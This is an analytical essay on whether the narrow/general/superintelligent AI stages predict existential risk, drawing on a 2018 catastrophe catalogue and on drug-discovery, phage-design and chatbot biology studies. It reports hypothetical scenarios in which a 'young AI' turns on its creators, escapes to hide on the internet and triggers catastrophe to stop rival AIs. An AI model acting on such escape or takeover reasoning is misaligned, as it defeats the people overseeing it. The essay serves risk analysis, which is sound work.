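# Narrow AI, General AI and Superintelligence as Stages for Assessing Existential Risk

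## The three stages and the claims about risk that rest on them

Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are names for three levels of machine ability. Researchers, companies and journalists use them to describe how far artificial intelligence has come. Many also use them to judge how dangerous it is, expecting bounded social harm from narrow systems, upheaval from general ones and a threat to human survival from superintelligent ones. This expectation rests on the three-stage model, the view that AI moves from ANI to AGI to ASI and that the stage it has reached indicates how grave the risk is.

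If the model is right, a government can deal with discrimination, accidents and lost jobs now and leave protection against extinction until AGI comes near. If the model is wrong, it may start too late, or watch for a stage when it should be watching for something else.

An ANI system performs one task or a small family of tasks, at any level of skill. A spam filter that misses half the spam and a chess program that beats every grandmaster are both ANI systems. Tim Urban, a blogger who did much to spread the three names, used the music service Pandora as his example in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. Pandora's software recommends songs to suit a listener's taste but cannot give dating advice.

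An AGI system matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether one exists, so the example here is hypothetical. A firm could employ a program as it would a new graduate, and the program could learn bookkeeping in one month, contract law in the next and warehouse planning after that, without engineers rebuilding it in between. Definitions differ on which tasks count and which humans set the standard, and the dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualifies is largely about those differences.

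An ASI system, which remains hypothetical, would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* suggests picturing it as, at minimum, a large number of closely coordinated AGIs, each well above the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. At that speed, a year of one expert's work would take under four days.

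### Where the terms come from

The names of the three stages come from people who were asking different questions. The British mathematician Irving John Good wrote about the top stage decades before anyone spoke of AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to design better machines, a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early.

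The contrast between weak and strong AI has another source in *Minds, brains, and programs* by the American philosopher John Searle (1980), which separated two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for testing hypotheses about thinking. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he attacked strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook, matches Chinese characters by shape, and hands out replies that any Chinese reader would take for a fluent speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

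Searle's argument assumes that the machine performs perfectly, so his distinction is not between narrow and general systems. A superintelligence could in principle lack a mind in his sense, and accepting his argument is not by itself a reason to feel safer. Later writers nevertheless used "strong AI" as another name for AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, goes further and defines both superintelligence and AGI as an intellect far above humans in every useful domain, which makes synonyms of three terms with different histories.

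*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war, contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud considered what would happen if advanced AI and self-replicating molecular-scale factories let states multiply their arsenals within days. Rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start a build-up first, and Gubrud thought the danger would be greatest while the technologies were emerging.

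The phrase did not catch on until the early 2000s, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he had been calling the book "Real AI". He explains in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too, in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel took it without much enthusiasm and heard about Gubrud only years later. By his account, he wanted a name for a kind of research, and risk played no part in the choice.

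In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of the highest stage, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He also argued that such an intellect could cause an existential catastrophe.

Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, arranged the three stages in sequence. The headings of this long essay, written for his blog *Wait But Why*, start with a world running on ANI, then follow a "road" from ANI to AGI and another from AGI to ASI. He titled the second part "Our Immortality or Extinction", so readers who might never open Bostrom's book could learn about the stages and the stakes together. Within five months Guan (2015), in a piece also titled *Wait But Why*, had recommended the series as "a perfect primer for the layperson" on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit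 that works on large-scale risks from technology. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, later made an audio version. The recommendation and the audio version are evidence of the essay's reach, but they don't prove that Urban alone popularised the scheme. Still, a reader who sees the three abbreviations side by side today is probably seeing his arrangement.

### Generality and performance

Urban places the stages on a single line, but the ability of machines varies in more than one dimension. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes a system's generality, which is how many kinds of task it can do, from its performance, which is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but weak, because people could ask them about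 almost any subject but the models were barely articulate.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, concludes that AGI arrived with language models, because he takes "general" to mean breadth alone. Others now use "AGI" to mean a machine far more capable than any human, which Agüera y Arcas would call ASI. Much of the disagreement is about whether "AGI" should refer to the breadth of a machine's abilities or to their level.

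Some notation makes the gap in the three-stage scheme easier to see. For each task *t* in a long list of cognitive tasks, *p*(*t*) is a system's score, where 1 is the score of a skilled human. An ANI system has useful scores, possibly very high ones, on only a few tasks. An AGI system has *p*(*t*) ≥ 1 for most or all tasks. An ASI system scores far above the best human on nearly all of them, so every ASI system also meets the definition of AGI.

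A system might score above 1 on 40 tasks out of 100, far above any human on 20 of those 40, and well below 1 on the other 60. None of the three stages fits this system, because it does too much to count as narrow and fails at too many tasks to count as general or superintelligent. Researchers call such a profile "jagged".

This matters for judging risk because a harm usually draws on only a handful of abilities. Breaking into a computer network, for example, takes skill with software and some persistence, but no grasp of property law. A system's scores on the tasks that a harm requires should therefore count for more than the stage assigned to it on the basis of its whole profile.

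### Three scales of harm

Societal harm is serious damage to people or institutions that a society can recover from. A global catastrophe is worldwide death or destruction that need not end humanity or its prospects. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Imagine three epidemics. The first causes societal harm. It kills 200,000 people in one country, overwhelms the hospitals and brings down the government, but the country works again ten years later. The second is a global catastrophe. It kills a billion people across every continent, but more than seven billion survive and can rebuild. The third kills everyone, and the chance of such an epidemic is an existential risk. Extinction is worse than a billion deaths by more than the difference in the number killed, because it also rules out every later generation.

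An outcome belongs at the top of the scale if humanity can never recover from it, however many people die. Suppose a regime takes power without killing anyone and uses AI to watch every person on Earth and put down every attempt at change, so effectively that nobody can ever remove it. Humanity would permanently lose most of what it might have become. That loss is existential, unlike the billion deaths, from which people could recover.

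A risk can be a small chance, so someone can consistently expect advanced AI to turn out well and still see a risk of catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38 per cent put at least a 10 per cent chance on catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction.

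The three-stage model usually combines the stages with the scales. It has no official version, and writers probably disagree most about the middle row.

| Stage | Typical harm | Who or what causes it | Is recovery possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI | Societal harm: unfair decisions, accidents, lost jobs | People who misuse the system or build it badly | Yes |
| AGI | Upheaval: mass unemployment, concentration of power, at worst a global catastrophe | Mostly the people, firms and states that control the system | Probably, at great cost |
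| ASI | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | The system itself, in pursuit of its own or badly chosen goals | No |

From the first stage to the last, the harm grows, its cause shifts from people to machines, and it becomes irreversible. The machine in the bottom row can cause this harm without malice. In his Wharton talk, Urban gave a standard example of a system whose only aim is to make paper clips. Once it is smarter than humans, it uses the atoms in their bodies as raw material.

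Gubrud's arms race does not fit the table well. Its technology belongs in or near the middle row, but states at war cause the damage, and they might do so while the technology is still emerging.

### Four claims in one model

The table combines four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The order claim is that the stages come in sequence. The recognition claim is that we can tell which stage we are in. The severity claim is that each stage has its own scale of harm. The timing claim is that existential danger begins when the late stages arrive. We can show that the claims are independent by describing, for each one, a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it is false and the other three are true.

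The claim about order is that there will be a period with human-level systems and no superhuman ones. It has to be about time, since every superintelligence also counts as an AGI. This claim could be false even if the claims about recognition, severity and timing hold. For example, engineers might have only single-purpose programs until a new method produces, in one step, a machine far beyond humans at everything. The middle stage would never happen, but everybody would notice the machine's arrival, narrow systems would have done only bounded harm before it, and existential danger would start on that day.

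A less abrupt version of the transition from AGI to ASI is easier to believe. If a system's abilities grow unevenly, its weakest skill may reach the human level only when the others are far past it. In that case, the first AGI would already be close to an ASI. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and if he is right, there is no obvious reason for progress to pause there.

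The claim about recognition concerns our knowledge, whereas the other three concern the machines and what they do. The stages could follow one another in order, each with the expected scale of harm, while people argued for ten years over which stage they were in. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected something like this, with a messy series of small improvements "progressively blurring the lines between narrow AI and AGI".

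Tests may not settle the argument over which stage a system has reached. ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?*, from an Australian research centre, gives the example of DALL-E, an image generator. It produces pictures that 99 per cent of people could not draw, but also mutant hands, a mistake that no human would make. It therefore ranks near the top or the bottom of a scale of ability depending on whether it is judged by its pictures or its mistakes. If the claim that we can recognise the stages were the only one to fail, the three-stage model would still be true, but nobody could act on it with confidence.

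The claim about severity could fail while those about order, recognition and timing hold. If a group used a program that only designs poisons to kill a hundred million people around the world, a narrow system would have helped to cause a global catastrophe, which the table does not allow for. Humanity could then recover, AGI and then ASI could arrive and be recognised by everybody, and extinction could become possible only with ASI. This example depends on the distinction between global catastrophe and existential risk. Someone who conflated the two would wrongly conclude that the claim about timing had failed too.

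Even if the severity claim is true and only a superintelligence could destroy humanity, the timing claim can be wrong in either direction. The first superintelligence might spend thirty years in a secure facility and become dangerous only when its owners connect it to factories and weapons, long after the ASI stage begins. Or its goals might follow from irreversible choices that developers made while all systems were still narrow. The deaths would still come with ASI, but the chance to prevent them would have passed before AGI existed.

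Glenn takes roughly this position in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations from the Millennium Project, a futures research group. He holds that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether ASI evolves to benefit humanity, and he complains that governments have worked out principles for ANI but paid little attention to those conditions. A government deciding when to act needs to know the last date on which action helps, even if the word "dangerous" may properly apply only to things that can already do damage.

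### The model in a 2026 paper

O'Neill and colleagues use the three stages in research on economics. They argue that AI built in an economy whose goal is endless growth is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks, and they look for remedies in post-growth economics, which puts wellbeing and environmental limits ahead of GDP growth. In a box near the start, they present ANI, AGI and ASI as levels of capability. They define ANI as a system that performs a single narrow function at human level or better. They write that most experts think present AI is still ANI, with Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as examples, but that some people disagree. They connect existential risk with ASI, reporting that some authors expect self-improving machines that pursue their own goals to lead to human extinction.

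ChatGPT is an odd example of a single narrow function. The same box reports that GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent on a framework covering ten cognitive domains. If the domains count equally, a system that was perfect in one and useless in the other nine would score 10 per cent. In practice, "ANI" here means "not yet AGI", which changes what the severity claim asserts. It is plausible that a song recommender can do only bounded harm, but much less obvious that this holds for every system short of AGI, however broad it is and however far it surpasses humans in the things it does well.

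The assumed stage also shapes the economic forecasts that O'Neill and colleagues compare. Some forecasters expect AI to have marginal effects on GDP, and others expect explosive growth. They disagree largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI, which cannot be observed yet, while economists, with a few exceptions, do not anticipate it.

Their main argument further weakens the link between an AI's stage and the severity of its risk. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames the resulting unemployment on the capitalist system rather than on AI. They extend this reasoning to human survival, suggesting that advanced AI may be much more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth than in one that aims at enough for everybody within the planet's limits. If they are right, the same superintelligence would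 pose a greater risk in one society than in another, so knowing its stage would not be enough to assess the risk.

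## A 2018 catalogue of catastrophes for each stage

The three-stage model gives each stage one typical harm. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) assigned several dozen catastrophes to levels of AI. They thought public debate had focused on two scenarios, robots taking jobs and a superintelligence turning everyone into paperclips. They also thought many other dangers had dropped out of discussion because they were unfashionable or because rival groups of researchers were in conflict.

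In the 2018 catalogue, an event counts as a catastrophe only if it leads to human extinction or the end of civilization. If narrow AI belongs anywhere in the catalogue, the severity claim that narrow systems can do only bounded harm is doubtful.

### Power and agency

One axis of the catalogue is the AI's power, which has three main levels. Narrow AI includes the game-playing and driving programs of 2018 and the "robotic brains" expected next, in military drones and home robots with some command of language. Young AI is more capable than most humans, less capable than a superintelligence, and already improving itself. Its sub-levels are the steps of an escape, in which the AI improves with its creators' help, turns against them (the "treacherous turn"), remains confined for a while, and then hides on the internet. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy.

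The other axis is whose agency causes the harm. People may make a mistake, intend mass murder, or accept a small chance of disaster for profit. The AI may have bugs or harmful goals, or it may obey people who mean harm. Several agents can also cause a disaster together even though each acts sensibly, as in an arms race. Some disasters have no agent behind them, for example when a program with no goals of its own gives advice that looks good but turns out badly.

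Turchin and Denkenberger chose these axes because the AI's power should indicate how much time is left to prepare, and the agency should indicate whom to watch: scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Their full table has eight rows and ten columns, with many empty cells. The version below keeps one scenario for each main combination.

| Level of AI | Human error | Human malice | The AI's own goals | Many agents | No agent |
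|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Accident in critical infrastructure | Swarms of killer drones | None listed | An automated economy that has no need of people | AI speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction |
| Young | None listed | A doomsday weapon for global blackmail | The AI kills humans to secure world domination | Robots replace humans | Simulations without feelings replace humans |
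| Mature | None listed | An AI built to be evil | The AI turns everything into paperclips | Cold war between two AIs | "Ignorant AI", probably one that ignores humanity |

The columns partly support the three-stage model. After the narrow level, human error disappears as a cause and the AI's own goals appear, so the cause shifts from people towards machines. But malice and the interaction of many agents are present at every level. The scale of harm does not grow from row to row because the catalogue includes only scenarios at the top of the scale.

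Some entries don't meet the catalogue's requirement for inclusion. The paper sets unemployment aside in its introduction but later includes it in the table. It also sets aside permanent damage to humanity's potential, yet discusses a worldwide dictatorship run on surveillance data. Both entries could be defended as routes to the end of civilization. Such a dictatorship might collapse completely, and people without work might sink into addiction and have few children. But if such routes count, a cell can represent the first step on a long path, and a filled cell shows only that somebody has described that path. The paper leaves relative probabilities to future work. The catalogue also excludes global catastrophes that humanity could recover from.

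### How narrow AI could end civilization

The authors include narrow AI because one superhuman skill is enough if it offers a way to hurt people.

Turchin and Denkenberger's most developed example is a computer virus with some AI in it. The virus would search for weaknesses in software, adapt itself to many kinds of hardware, and write phishing emails that imitate the victim's own correspondence. The damage would depend on which machines it infected. Infecting a few nuclear control systems could be enough to cause a global catastrophe, while causing human extinction with hacked robots might take billions of them.

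According to the 2018 catalogue, a virus that struck only one domain, such as cars or power stations, would not cause extinction. That would take many viruses at once, or one that infected almost every computer and was designed for maximum damage. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. The catalogue also describes killer drones as more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and notes that few computer systems at the time could directly harm anyone. It is therefore fair to say that narrow AI could bring about most of these scenarios, but not that it already can.

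Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the means of destruction already exist and even a very limited program could contribute to the mistake that launches them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computerised warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a control system that fails with no one to overrule it, or a planning program that recommends striking first. Maas (2023) sees a similar danger across defence, where AI creates new opportunities for technical failure and operator error and may make escalation more likely.

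Narrow AI also needs different precautions. Much research on superintelligence is about giving a machine good goals, but that would not protect against a virus built as a weapon, because the virus would already do exactly what its makers want.

The catalogue's "narrow" category includes programs that chat, model the world and pursue subgoals, so in practice "narrow" means AI that cannot improve itself. Yet one entry in the category is "self-improving" ransomware, a virus that would collect ransoms in cryptocurrency and pay people to add new features. It presumably still counts as narrow because human programmers would do the improving.

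### Young AI and the peak of danger

Bostrom and others had described an AI that begins to improve itself and soon outclasses everything else. Turchin and Denkenberger treated the middle of this process as a separate stage because they expected an AI there to behave differently from a finished superintelligence. It would be only slightly more capable than humans, and it would be short of time, since its owners might switch it off or a rival might overtake it. Its final goal would hardly affect its behavior yet, because an AI built to make paperclips and an AI built to help people would both have to survive and gain power first. The benevolent one might still choose a gentler method if that didn't endanger its success.

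A young AI's limited ability could make it more destructive. An AI that could build its own molecular-scale machines would probably be able to take over the world without killing anyone. A young AI would have to use cruder means, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a fairly simple bioweapon. If this is right, danger doesn't rise steadily with intelligence, and a scheme with no stage between AGI and ASI leaves out the most dangerous period.

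They support the point about time pressure with a calculation. If about 100 teams are trying to build AGI and all succeed within two years of each other, at evenly spaced intervals, a new AGI appears about every seven days. An AI that rewrites itself has to test each new version, so a week may be too short to gain a decisive lead. The first AI would therefore have a strong reason to stop the others, and causing a global catastrophe might be the most effective way to do it.

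The seven-day estimate depends heavily on the guess of 100 teams. The paper also counts about ten main players, and if only they could succeed, the same calculation would give 73 days. Its other reason for an escaped AI to act quickly is stronger because it doesn't depend on how far behind the other teams are. The AI's owners would probably still have its source code and could send a copy to hunt it down.

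The 2018 paper estimates that the probability and seriousness of AI failures will peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains global power. It predicts a decline afterwards because it considers the late failure it describes, in which a world-ruling AI halts and the systems it controls fail too, improbable. That reason doesn't cover the paperclip maximizer, which is also in the mature row. The estimate makes more sense if it is about when people can still change the outcome. Once an AI with bad goals rules the world, nobody can prevent the deaths, even if they haven't happened yet. On that reading, the last chance to act comes before superintelligence.

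### Using power as a calendar

Turchin and Denkenberger classify scenarios by power partly because power "correlates with time". This holds for the most advanced system in existence as long as progress continues, but much less for the dangers. Narrow systems will still exist when stronger ones arrive, and Turchin and Denkenberger themselves say that a narrow virus becomes more destructive as robots and vehicles multiply, especially if superintelligence is long delayed. Narrow AI could therefore be most dangerous after young AI has appeared.

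Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, added a reason to separate power from danger. He treats killing everyone as a computational task that better tools make easier. Cheaper DNA synthesis, for instance, could make a program more dangerous without any change to its code. He also defines "Dangerous AI" by its ability to facilitate a global catastrophe, whether or not it counts as AGI. The definition covers an AI that can win most real-world conflicts with humans, a program that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and a state that has merged with an AI-based system of government. Turchin, who co-wrote the 2018 catalogue, had thus stopped using the stage of an AI as the test of its danger.

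A separate weakness of the catalogue is that it misreports the survey its dates largely come from. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers in mid-2016 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 respondents, 21 per cent of those invited, together gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2061. Turchin and Denkenberger report that around 10 per cent of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. This gets the year wrong and mistakes a probability for a share of people, since every respondent could have given a 10 per cent chance without any of them expecting the event.

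The wording of the question also changed the dates by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the automation of every occupation, the 50 per cent point was 122 years away. The catalogue takes its date for human-level AI from this survey, but the survey fits poorly with a short period of young AI, which in the catalogue may last from weeks to years. The median respondent saw only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after reaching human level.

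Turchin later rejected median dates for this purpose. He argues that an engineer needs to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse, and half of the probability lies before the median. He defined the earliest plausible arrival of Dangerous AI as the point where its probability reaches 10 per cent, and put it before 2030.

### Precursors of the narrow scenarios

Some of the narrow scenarios now have real precursors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, collects cases up to September 2025, the clearest of which involve drones. According to reports to the UN Security Council, autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. Both sides in Ukraine have used loitering munitions, aircraft that circle over an area and then crash into a target, and Israel has attacked with AI-guided drone swarms in Gaza. The present use of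 these weapons does not threaten civilization.

Parts of the AI virus already exist. Criminals can buy tools that write malicious code and tailor phishing emails to the recipient. BlackMamba, a demonstration program, keeps producing new variants of itself that security software does not recognise as related. In one set of tests, AI agents broke into 73 per cent of their targets without human guidance. None of these cases involves ransomware that pays for its own improvement. The closest case for dangerous biotechnology is a 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model, which was done only on paper and concerned toxic chemicals rather than germs.

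The most telling accident in infrastructure was a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI. It stopped flights, surgery and bank transactions and cost over 5 billion dollars. People have made the same kind of error in developing AI, on a tiny scale. While OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, somebody reversed a sign in the code that rewarded the model, and it learned to write text as offensive as possible while the researchers slept.

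Other catastrophes in the catalogue had no comparable precursor by that date. No robot army had turned on people after a mistaken command, no state had used narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and no economy was running without humans.

The precursors make the early steps of the scenarios more credible, but the catalogue's catastrophes mostly require failures in many domains at once. The best evidence that this can happen is the CrowdStrike outage, in which one error hit several industries together. But all of them recovered, which is also evidence that such failures need not become catastrophes.

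### Ordering the risks by severity

Grey and Segerie instead group risks by scale, from individual and local harms through catastrophes to existential outcomes, roughly matching the three scales of harm already described. They also sort risks by cause: misuse by people, misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and systemic effects that no single actor intended.

This includes the harms that the catalogue leaves out. The local band alone covers over 1,000 incidents in a public database, from car crashes to biased lending decisions. Readers can also trace how the harms from one technology become more severe, from drones that kill soldiers to an automated war that escalates before anyone can intervene. The catalogue covers only the most severe end of that range.

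However, ranking risks by severity gives little indication of lead time. An engineered pandemic belongs in the same severity band whether its makers needed a 2025 chatbot or a scientific AI system that nobody has built. Grey and Segerie open with a diagram in which risk grows with capability, but they call its curves illustrative. The bands also classify outcomes, so one cause may belong in several. For example, Grey and Segerie treat mass unemployment first as a catastrophe that could destabilise whole economies, and later as a path to the permanent loss of human influence.

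The boundaries are also loose. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population, and one of their examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was at most 6 per cent of the roughly 1.8 billion people alive at the time, so the example fits only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and survived.

The choice of ordering matters most for slow harms. Grey and Segerie describe "enfeeblement", the gradual loss of human skill and judgement through reliance on AI. It could begin with a navigation app that weakens people's sense of direction and become irreversible decades later, under far more capable systems, without any event to mark the change. Its final severity is easy to state, but it would span several rows of a catalogue arranged by stage.

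## A narrow system with mass-casualty potential: the 2022 drug-discovery test

The 2022 drug-discovery experiment began as a thought experiment for Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference held in Switzerland every two years to assess trends in biology and chemistry that might threaten national security. For the 2021 meeting, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses machine learning to look for drugs, considered how somebody could misuse their software and then tried it on a computer.

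The software proposes new molecules, and the company normally has it avoid any that it predicts will be toxic. For the test, Urbina and colleagues had it look for toxic ones. It produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to their commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, quoted in Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022). *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that these included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina recalls that the test "felt a little surreal" because it was so much like the company's ordinary work.

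The experiment is a fair test of the severity claim because a program that only proposes molecules and predicts their properties is narrow on any definition. A defender of the three-stage model could object that the worst narrow scenarios in the 2018 catalogue involve systems already on the way to AGI, but that objection does not apply to this program.

### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the software predicted. The known agents among the candidates suggest that the search was going in the right direction, but they don't confirm the prediction for any new molecule. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* puts it, more cautiously than most accounts, the team did show how easily people can redirect a drug-design program and how much the search then yields. That hazard remains even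 if many of the predictions are wrong.

A longer list of poisons may not make an attack more likely. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the spectre of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarks that the world already has enough of them. Suppose an attacker has to choose a poison, obtain the materials, produce it and release it, with a one in ten chance of success at each step. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a one in 10,000 chance of success. A program that made the choice of poison certain to succeed would raise this to one in 1,000. But it would not help an attacker who was content with a known poison and so already had no trouble with that step.

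The scale of a chemical attack is also limited because a poison doesn't multiply. Someone who wanted to kill a billion people with it would have to make and spread enough for a billion people. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow system could contribute to mass casualties in one place, which usually counts as societal harm on the scales used here. A virus, however, copies itself, so a narrow system that helped somebody design a dangerous one could contribute to a global catastrophe.

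### Models that design working viruses

Biological design software has advanced considerably since 2022. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* uses the term "biological AI models" for models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, rather than ordinary language. Researchers can use them to replace some laboratory trial and error with computer predictions. The problem is the same as with the drug-discovery software, because a model that helps design an influenza antibody could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

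Genome language models belong to this group. They learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's underlying model learns patterns in text. Brian Hie's team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Hie says in Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* that this was the first time AI had generated an entire genome. The team released the results in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published them in August 2026.

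Unlike Urbina and colleagues, Hie's team built what the computer proposed. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers generated and filtered thousands of sequences, selected nearly 300 and assembled 285. Sixteen of these produced phages that reproduced and killed *E. coli*. Some outcompeted phiX174, a natural phage, and a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174.

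About 94 per cent of the assembled phage designs did not work, although each had passed the team's selection on the computer. The failure rate for toxic molecules could be higher or lower, but the phage results are a reason not to count all 40,000 candidates as weapons.

People also disagree about how original the sixteen phages are. The blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in phages, argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that "novel" is an overstatement because the designs stay close to a known template. The post compares the project to training a language model on poems that include 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, prompting it with the opening line, and then announcing that it can write poetry. Drug Target Review, a trade publication, reports that the sixteen genomes differed substantially from one another. Both could be right, since variations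 on one template can differ from each other and still be recognisably based on it. If eukaryote is right, the models are much further from inventing a virus than the headlines suggest. Even so, eukaryote wants this line of research to stop.

A model that can design phages may not be able to design human viruses. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and found that the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. This is encouraging, but it depends on leaving out that data, which the next developer might not do. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports the concern that similar methods could work on small viruses with pandemic potential.

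### What chatbots did for beginners

A model like Evo 2 is most useful to people who can already run a laboratory, whereas much of the concern about general chatbots is that they might help people who cannot. Citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies regard biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks, but that few researchers have tested whether a model's high scores on biology questions translate into better work by people in a physical laboratory.

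They therefore ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. One group of 76 could use the internet but not chatbots. The other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

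The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is far too small to show that chatbots hindered participants.

The result is also poor evidence that chatbots made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time.

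The more detailed measures somewhat favoured the chatbots. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people succeeded in the chatbot group than in the internet group. In a pooled analysis added after the results were in, they estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest disadvantage) to 2.62 (a considerable benefit).

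Participants struggled most where the chatbots worked with DNA sequences, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A beginner could not easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part is learning to handle cells and equipment. Using chatbots more did not predict success at growing cells.

The trial's results could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. A real attempt would be harder, because the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But the newest models they used date from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biological systems have since reduced errors in sequence analysis. They warn against treating their figures as a worst case. One of the funders, the Frontier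 Model Forum, is an industry body that might have welcomed a reassuring result, but it had only an advisory role in the design, and the team registered its main measure in advance.

The trial and the phage study suggest that a narrow system can be better than a general one at a dangerous part of the work. The chatbots failed at sequence design, which is close to what genome language models do well. A chatbot that could operate such a model for its user might combine the strengths of both, and it would be hard to classify the resulting danger as coming from narrow AI or from something more general.

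### How far this is from extinction

Even if somebody completed every step and released a designed pathogen, a billion deaths would still be far from extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. The team examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. It looked at nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate).

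Vermeer's team judged nuclear war the least likely route to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thinks some people would probably survive. Humans live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The smoke would also amount to less than the ash from the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

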